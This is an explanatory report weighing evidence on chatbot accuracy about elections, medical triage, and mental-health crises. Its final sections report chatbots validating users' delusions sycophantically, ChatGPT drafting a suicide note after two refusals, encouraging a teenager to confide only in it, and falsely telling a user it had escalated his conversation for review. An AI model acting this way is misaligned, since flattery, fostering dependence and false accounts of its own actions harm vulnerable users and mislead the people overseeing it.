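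The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failing answers must have failed only on bias or sourcing. Forum AI's sourcing standard included the use of foreign state media, which the chatbots cited in 35% of answers on foreign policy, according to News Times (2026).

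IFPG's researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what people type. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers separately counted errors that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, and found them in 5.9% of answers. Error rates on these questions varied widely by product, with one in three of Claude's answers wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

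| Audit | Date | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Jan–Feb 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| IFPG (Gardner) | Oct 2026 | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD (de la Fuente and colleagues), English | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| IFPG (Gardner) | Oct 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| ISD (de la Fuente and colleagues), English | June 2026 | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
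| Forum AI (Bloomberg Government) | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD (de la Fuente and colleagues), Spanish | June 2026 | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 45% |
| Forum AI (Bloomberg Government) | Published May 2026 | Fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Depending on how failure is defined, the English answers in the ISD audit have a failure rate of 12% or 29%, and the Forum AI answers have a rate of 36% or 90%. The hardest choice is whether to count omissions. An omitted deadline can prevent someone from voting as surely as a wrong one, but few sources of any kind give a voter every exception in one reply. Neither de la Fuente and colleagues nor States United put the same questions to an ordinary search engine or a county clerk, so their figures don't show whether chatbot users end up worse informed than other voters.

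The date of a test also matters. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects gathered more than 40 election officials, journalists and AI experts to rate the answers of five models. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 told them that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the country. Chatbots have very likely improved since then, but the drop from about half in 2024 to 12% in 2026 is a poor measure of that improvement because the questions and raters were different. The two rounds by States United are a closer comparison, although the first covered six states and the second only three. The problem also persists elsewhere. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* cites a test before Scotland's election in May 2026 in which chatbots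 got 34% of questions wrong.

### What The Washington Post's 48% means

Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, which produced more than 3,000 guides. The Washington Post published the results in October 2026 as *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Some guides had glaring errors. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year, and Claude listed a candidate for Wyoming state treasurer as running for the Senate.

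Wilkins (2026) reported in the Futurism article *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that chatbots got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent". This misreads the figure, which is the share of guides that did not name a congressional district. Of the guides that did name one, 22% named the wrong one. Out of every 100 guides, about 48 gave no district, 11 gave a wrong one and 41 gave the right one.

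A voter guide that names the wrong district leads voters to study candidates they cannot vote for. A guide that names no district is not much use either, since every voter had a House race on the ballot, but voters can see that the district is missing and look it up. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

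### AI-written sources and the developers' repairs

Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of them apparently written by AI. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a mistake about the county's district from a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him and corrected the page. The Ballot Brief, one of the sites that chatbots cited most, is also largely produced by AI tools, though its founder says it draws on official sources.

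In these cases, retrieval introduced new errors, and the citations made them look checked. This does not seem to be typical. In the ISD audit, government sites supplied 60% of the citations for ordinary questions, and civic nonprofits supplied another 25%. Small AI-written sites may matter more for questions about local candidates, because official information about them is scattered across thousands of offices.

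Amazon told the Post it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. Google said its systems check claims against trusted data, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources so people can judge them. Anthropic pointed to its testing and safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also partnered with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information. Anthropic said its partnership would bring state-specific information into conversations with Claude. De la Fuente and colleagues note that their June test may have come too early to show the full benefit. But Schaul and Duncan found that the partnerships had not prevented significant errors, and Claude's poor result in the IFPG study dates from October. A chatbot with access to good data may still not use it. The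 Next Web cites a test in which ChatGPT's search feature failed completely 57% of the time, although some of the articles in the test came from publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI.

ChatGPT and Claude also show a link to a trusted partner's site beneath many answers about elections. Most of the chatbots the Post tested included a warning or a referral to official tools, though often at the bottom of a long, partly wrong reply. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told the Post that such disclaimers have limited effect.

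### How many voters ask chatbots

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports Pew's figure of 8% of adults. Pew surveyed 5,273 people on 12–18 October, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Schaul and Duncan cite a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic organisation, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

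The two surveys seem to have measured different things. Pew asked about chatbots and the 2026 elections. The other figure, as the Post describes it, covers AI in general, which could include the summaries above search results, and is not limited to one election. The broader definition includes far more people. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults come across such summaries at least sometimes, and the newsletter Anchor Change argues that most of them will think they have just googled something.

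Neither figure shows how many voters read AI-written election answers. The 8% leaves out people who saw a summary without asking for one, but the 77% covers searches on every subject, and Google had begun withholding summaries from many election searches in February. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), based on a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, found that 62% were likely to use Google to learn about candidates and 15% were likely to use a chatbot. The poll could not measure how many of those Google searches would produce an AI summary.

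In the same poll, voters of colour and people under 35 were the most exposed. In both groups, 21% expected to use a chatbot, compared with 12% of white voters and 8% of people over 65. Voters of colour therefore lack the partial protection from errors that lower-income Americans get from using chatbots less. Their greater use may also benefit them, since people turn to chatbots for a quick and seemingly neutral way to sort through campaign literature and advertising (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

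### Has anyone lost a vote?

Eight per cent of American adults is roughly 20 million people. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote, and IFPG's rate of 5.9% applied, about 1.2 million would have received an answer that could mislead them. This is only an illustration, because most of the people in Pew's 8% had asked about candidates or issues, and nobody knows how many of those who got a bad answer about voting rules would have acted on it without checking.

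None of the audits tracked voters through the election, so none measured an effect on turnout or rejected ballots. Such an effect would be hard to detect from official records alone, because a county can record that a voter confirmed a signature too late but has no reason to record where the voter got the wrong date. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, written after the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) described a meeting of researchers held just before the vote and wrote that fundamental questions about the technology's reliability and effectiveness were still open.

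Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* provides some evidence that AI can help voters. Researchers built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Compared with other participants, those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party and a closer match between their own views and those of their chosen candidates. However, the researchers measured intentions, which people do not always carry out. The guide also relied on a vetted source, so the experiment is weak evidence about general chatbots, which may take their facts from unvetted websites.

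## Do chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness?

People who feel ill have to decide whether to wait, see a doctor or go to hospital, and more of them now consult a chatbot. In a May 2026 survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, 29% of Americans said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*).

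Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triage is advising more. According to *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, under-triage can delay treatment until a patient deteriorates, while over-triage uses up resources and crowds emergency departments, which harms other patients.

Language models do very well on medical exams, but these exams don't measure whether people make better decisions with a chatbot than without one. Measuring that requires an experiment on people.

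### An experiment with 1,298 people

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each person read one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants then chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

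The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing so compared with people using the models, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. It was also more likely to identify the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

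The models did less well at choosing an action, picking the right one 56.3% of the time when working alone. People using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The experiment used invented cases of mostly common conditions, so nobody was frightened or in pain. It also compared chatbots with a good alternative, because British participants could consult a free and trusted public website. The result is therefore strong evidence that these three models did not improve on ordinary searching in Britain, but weaker evidence about places where the alternatives are worse.

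### Where the conversations went wrong

Users left some details out of what they told the model, and it suggested a relevant condition less often in these conversations than when it had the whole scenario. Users also left correct suggestions from the model out of their final answers.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation | User's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
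| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to investigate the first loss. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

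The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

The number of suggestions helps explain the second loss. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. This is unsurprising, since people who can reliably distinguish between conditions such as migraine and brain haemorrhage have less need to consult a chatbot.

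### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but in several cases where a model scored above 80%, users succeeded less than 20% of the time. An exam question supplies the important facts in medical language, and the candidate only has to choose an answer. It doesn't test whether a model can get those facts from a worried person or explain the answer so that the person acts on it.

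Simulated patients performed differently from the human participants, although they seem like a better test because they hold a conversation. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language and to act as though it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. Their results were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

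More importantly, the simulations did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. Simulated scores for choosing an action only weakly predicted the human results, and those for naming conditions did not predict them at all. This is likely because a model playing a patient reports its scripted symptoms more consistently than a person does, regardless of how much medical knowledge it is told to have.

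Many other studies of medical chatbots have simpler weaknesses. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 papers and found that only one fully described the version of the model it tested. Almost two thirds judged the chatbots' answers against a subjective standard. The review covered papers published up to October 2023, so reporting may have improved since.

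### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better in medical tests but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. The best-known evaluation of a newer product, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), did not involve users. OpenAI announced the ChatGPT Health service in January 2026 and, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), opened it to American adults in July. The researchers wrote 60 cases, gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, and made it choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

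The chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only home care. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It did not send anyone with a minor complaint to an emergency department, so over-triage would usually have meant an unnecessary appointment.

The 52% figure represents 33 errors in 64 answers, and those answers covered only four cases and two illnesses. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a further test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, none of the chatbot's 128 answers understated the urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is developing.

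Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 cases. They varied the wording of the cases (the original clinical wording or a patient's words) and the answer format (a letter or free text). On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage varied threefold.

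| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original test format | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the actual advice was typically to be seen that day. For the diabetic patient with no test results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scoring system had no category for a conditional plan like this.

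The two teams also disagree about the right medical advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases. The doctor who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. That was one doctor's opinion, whereas three doctors had set the original standard.

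The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency. But the replication doesn't show that the product is safe, because it tested the underlying models and not ChatGPT Health. A conditional plan also relies on the patient to read all of it and check its conditions. Someone without a glucose meter may be unable to do the check, and someone who stops reading after "get seen today" may miss the part about the emergency department. Bean's participants often failed to use correct advice that was much simpler.

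An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar objection to the test, telling DHInsights that people are meant to use the product over several messages and add details as they go. The researchers replied that their cases were clearer and more complete than what most patients would type. Both points are reasonable, and researchers could settle the matter by preparing the patient's answers to follow-up questions before the test, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend.

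OpenAI has since reported large improvements. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it asked doctors to answer typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access. A separate panel of doctors rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the first group's and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI also says that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, though readers can't tell from a relative fall how many errors remain.

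These results make it harder to blame poor outcomes on chatbots' lack of medical knowledge. They do not show that people have become better at turning a good answer into a good decision, which was the second point of failure in Bean's experiment. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 performed best, but all three still made major safety errors and rated some cases as less urgent than they were.

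### What people plan to do with the advice

Urgent advice helps only if people follow it. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed 116,890 sessions on a public symptom-checking website in 2025. Visitors chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, which both used the same conventional medical software to judge urgency. The chatbot's language model only handled the conversation.

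Some visitors then answered a survey about what they intended to do:

| Advice | Planned to follow it, chatbot | Planned to follow it, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

Even with the chatbot, more than three quarters of those advised to go to an emergency department did not plan to. Some may have had good reason, if the advice was too cautious, and some of those told to call an ambulance may have planned to travel by car. The comparison between the two tools is less certain because people chose their own tool, and only 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users completed the survey. The researchers also work for the company that makes both tools.

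Some evidence from real patients exists for the older kind of symptom checker. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for prospective studies of real patients published up to November 2025. They found four, all of rule-based tools. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, although the studies defined these differently. None of the studies systematically assessed injuries or other adverse events. None compared accuracy between social groups, although two had collected enough information to try.

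### Does the advice depend on who is asking?

To isolate the model's part in an unequal outcome, researchers keep the medical facts the same and change only the patient's described identity.

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 16 versions of each case, varying whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was male or female, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of cases with Black patients and 14.3% of cases with white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a serious one. The results are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more.

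One of the diabetes cases shows why small numbers are a problem. The chatbot under-triaged four of eight versions with a Black patient and one of eight with a white patient. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier research which found that general-purpose models changed their recommendations with a patient's race or sex. They suggest that ChatGPT Health may include protections that those models lacked, but their data cannot confirm this.

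The relative's opinion had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all recommendations stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

The way a patient writes may also affect accuracy, but it is difficult to change a message's style without changing its content. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 60 cases in a patient's voice, then replaced eight of the rewrites after a doctor found that they had altered the facts or the apparent urgency. With the corrected versions and free-text answers, accuracy was 9 points lower than in the original test for Claude Opus 4.6 and almost unchanged for GPT-5.4. When the models answered the same rewrites by choosing a letter, average accuracy rose above the original level, so everyday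 language alone did not prevent them from recognising the problem.

These rewrites did not imitate the writing of any particular group, so they can't show whether people with less education or weaker English get worse medical advice. Tests outside medicine have looked at this more directly. Chatbots' inconsistency also complicates such comparisons. When two of Bean's participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

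### A chatbot designed with its users

If people leave out symptoms because they don't know what matters, a chatbot can ask about them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built P&P Care, described in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, to do this. They worked with 36 patients, caregivers and health workers in Beijing. One participant said of existing chatbots, "I worry that I fail to provide the correct information". P&P Care runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It asks about symptoms, medical history and living conditions before suggesting possible diagnoses, and it accepts speech. The team also made lessons of up to 30 seconds each on how to start, steer and end a consultation.

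The trial included 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. All of them consulted the chatbot, but a randomly chosen half received the lessons first. Assessors who did not know which people had received the lessons scored each conversation for how aware the person was of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

This is good evidence that a little preparation helps people use a medical chatbot. Every group used the chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether it is better than a doctor or a web search. The researchers had wanted a group that received usual care, but there were too few doctors, and those available were reluctant to record their work.

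The study compared the trial conversations with 110 recorded consultations at clinics and 110 from a telemedicine service. The chatbot with lessons scored 4.13 for diagnosis, compared with 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for telemedicine. But these patients were not randomly assigned, and a transcript is an unfair record of a clinic visit because in 39% of the clinic consultations the doctor examined the patient, for instance by listening to the chest, which a chatbot cannot do. The study also did not follow the patients to find out whether they got better.

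People aged 40 and over gained twice as much from the lessons as younger people (0.76 points against 0.38), contrary to the common assumption that older people adapt poorly to technology. Rural participants gained less than urban ones (0.53 against 0.73), but Li and colleagues report that awareness in the two areas converged.

Weak network connections were another obstacle for rural users. In an early pilot, only four of ten people in mountainous areas could complete a consultation, a problem that testing only in Beijing would not have revealed. The engineers had to redesign the system to work on weak networks.

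The trial also suggests that people may be poor judges of what they have learned. Participants with and without the lessons rated their own awareness almost equally, although the assessors found a clear difference between the two groups. In the KFF survey, 56% of those who use AI for health information were confident that they could tell true answers from false ones.

### Compared with what?

The main argument for medical chatbots is access to care. Li and colleagues cite figures of 12.8 general practitioners per 10,000 people in Western Europe, 2.77 in China and 0.9 in Eastern Africa. According to DHInsights, OpenAI reported that about 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours and that more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the study critical of ChatGPT Health, told Healthcare Brew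 (2026) that "the need for these tools is real".

These numbers show a need, but whether a chatbot meets it depends on what people would otherwise have done. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency and a chatbot leads 800 of them to seek care in time. The chatbot does harm if they would otherwise have called a nurse who got 900 of them to hospital, but it helps 200 people if they would otherwise have guessed and only 600 would have gone. The same error rate can therefore be unacceptable for a patient with a good doctor but an improvement for a patient without one.

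For many people, though, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, since people with access to one usually have access to the other. Bean's control group did at least as well by searching. However, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented and hard for laypeople to evaluate, with results that can emphasize severe or unlikely diseases and increase anxiety. A chatbot can combine the information and answer follow-up questions. Its advantage is probably greatest for people who struggle to search or read, such as the older and less literate users in Li's pilot who preferred to speak.

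People without a doctor also lack a second opinion that might catch an illness the chatbot rated as less urgent than it was. For them, an unnecessary appointment may mean a bill or a day's lost wages. Even correct advice to see a doctor within 48 hours is of little use to someone who can't get an appointment. In Ramaswamy's test, mentioning a lack of insurance, transport or time off work had no significant effect on how urgently ChatGPT Health recommended care. This is partly reassuring, because poverty does not make an illness less urgent. But the test measured only urgency, and a patient without insurance also needs to know where to find care they can afford.

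## What happens when people in crisis and children confide in chatbots?

People who confide in a chatbot about loneliness, fear or thoughts of suicide may return to it daily for months. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. A separate study found that the share among teenagers and young adults was as high as one in five. Many use general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which companies do not market as health care.

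### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

In autumn 2024 Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, used a prompt she found on Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her human therapist, her parents and her best friend had not known that she was suicidal. Months later the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared them with NPR.

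Some of the chatbot's replies would pass a test of single answers. When Rottenberg mentioned suicidal thoughts, it advised her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and call 988, the American crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time. (Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, describes this as help with editing.)

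Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests rather than to her state of mind. Whiteside would have begun with the suicidal thoughts, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. The chatbot never explored why Rottenberg would not tell her therapist. Reiley adds that it did not assess how likely her daughter was to act, and that its long bulleted lists were easy to ignore.

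Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have opened up to someone and might be alive. That is plausible, but the log isn't enough to establish it, because without the chatbot Rottenberg might have told no one. Protections based on a list of vulnerable groups are poorly suited to cases like Rottenberg's. She was an educated adult with attentive parents, doctors and a therapist, and her situation, including a deep shame about being ill, made her vulnerable.

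### How the conversations go wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users rather than answer accurately. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had not caught the problem before launch.

Other models do this too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, Claude's developer. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it most often did so through sycophantic validation. In some conversations, users claimed that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users' stories grew more elaborate with each reply. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate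 or severe potential for this kind of harm than to the average conversation. Training on such ratings may therefore reinforce the behaviour.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less well in longer conversations, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. One reason, given in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, is that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the earliest messages in a very long chat drop out, possibly including the first sign of danger. The article also points to the amount of computation, which rises a hundredfold when a conversation becomes ten times longer. That increase alone doesn't explain why a model's judgement would get worse.

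The best-documented long conversation is that of Allan Brooks, whose transcripts exceed a million words. Adler (2025) analysed them with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. When Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, examined ChatGPT's messages with OpenAI's own safety tools, the tools repeatedly flagged them. It is unclear whether OpenAI was using these tools on users' chats at the time.

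Companion products such as Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, attract users mainly by simulating intimacy, but general-purpose chatbots simulate it too. In court records that PolitiFact quotes, ChatGPT told Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, that his brother knew only the side of him that Raine let him see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was "Still listening. Still your friend." Raine died by suicide seven months later, aged 16. A reply like this can comfort a lonely person, but it also gives him a reason not to confide in his brother. Adults are susceptible too. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how 54-year-old Micky Small went to a beach in April 2025 to meet a supposed soulmate called Aven.

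Finally, a conversation may not reach a human who could help, or may reach one too late. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, it replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, which Adler found was false. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

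### A tiny rate and a large count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of crisis. The company defined each problem, had outside experts review the definitions, and used them to detect matching conversations. NPR applied the estimate for suicidal planning to the 900 million users OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. The table extends this calculation to the other two estimates.

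| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the counts can't be added together. OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false positives and that small changes in method can alter the results substantially. According to the Raine family's lawsuit, as quoted in Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, the company's moderation technology is up to 99.8% accurate. If that meant wrongly flagging 0.2% of users who were not at risk, it would produce about 1.8 million false alarms a week, more than the 1.35 million in the first row. Estimating a rate as low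 as 0.15% therefore requires a detector that is almost never wrong, or a careful correction for its errors.

Sharma and colleagues studied how far conversations might distort users' beliefs, moral judgements or actions. They took conversations from one week in December 2025 and used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distortion in each remaining conversation, from none to severe. It also rated the user's apparent vulnerability.

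In 0.076% of conversations, there was severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs, and in about one in 300, the user was severely vulnerable. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, the text suggested that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The researchers consider this a likely minimum because many people never return to tell a chatbot that it misled them.

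More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as a match. The severe level also includes fabricated information, so the 76,000 is not a count of people with delusions. OpenAI's percentages can't be directly compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and Anthropic's are shares of conversations.

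Neither company's number shows that a chatbot caused anyone's distress. The rate of suicidal people would be far higher among crisis line callers than among ChatGPT users, but that wouldn't mean crisis lines make people suicidal. To estimate a chatbot's effect, researchers need to know how similar people fare without one.

### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

People already in distress have good reason to turn to a chatbot that is free and available at any hour. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles. Heavy users would therefore tend to have worse mental health than other people even if chatbots had no effect on it.

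This selection problem affects much of the evidence. In a study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But participants chose how much to use it, so distress may have led to heavy use or resulted from it. According to the New York Times investigation, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and a suggestion to nudge users to take breaks was not acted on for months. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm rose with a user's vulnerability, but this is also an association. Claude may respond worse to vulnerable people, or people in crisis may raise subjects on which a bad answer is more likely.

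A 2026 paper in *JMIR Mental Health* links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. It also reports short-term reductions in loneliness, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*. The paper draws on existing studies, so its evidence about causes is no stronger than theirs.

Case reports have a different weakness because they lack a comparison. A transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote to Allan Brooks and in what order, but not how he would have fared that month without it. Still, when a chatbot repeatedly tells a man that his delusion is true, it is reasonable to suspect that this strengthened the delusion, even if the chatbot didn't start it.

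Randomised trials avoid the selection problem, and some have found benefits. The best-known trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, tested Therabot, a chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers to treat mental illness. It enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen more among those given Therabot than among those on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. The result supports purpose-built, supervised chatbots, but it is weak evidence about a general-purpose chatbot following a prompt from Reddit.

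The trial and the case reports could both be accurate, because a chatbot can relieve many people's distress and seriously harm a few. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial of 210 people will almost certainly include no cases of it.

Reiley wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. To learn about causes, the researchers would also need conversations from similar people who survived, to check whether worrying replies were just as typical there. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that experts are unsure how chatbots should handle such crises.

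### Where the lawsuits stand

The first widely known suit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. According to IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Is Not A Therapist'*, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, rejecting the companies' argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's statements. The companies settled this and other families' suits in 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

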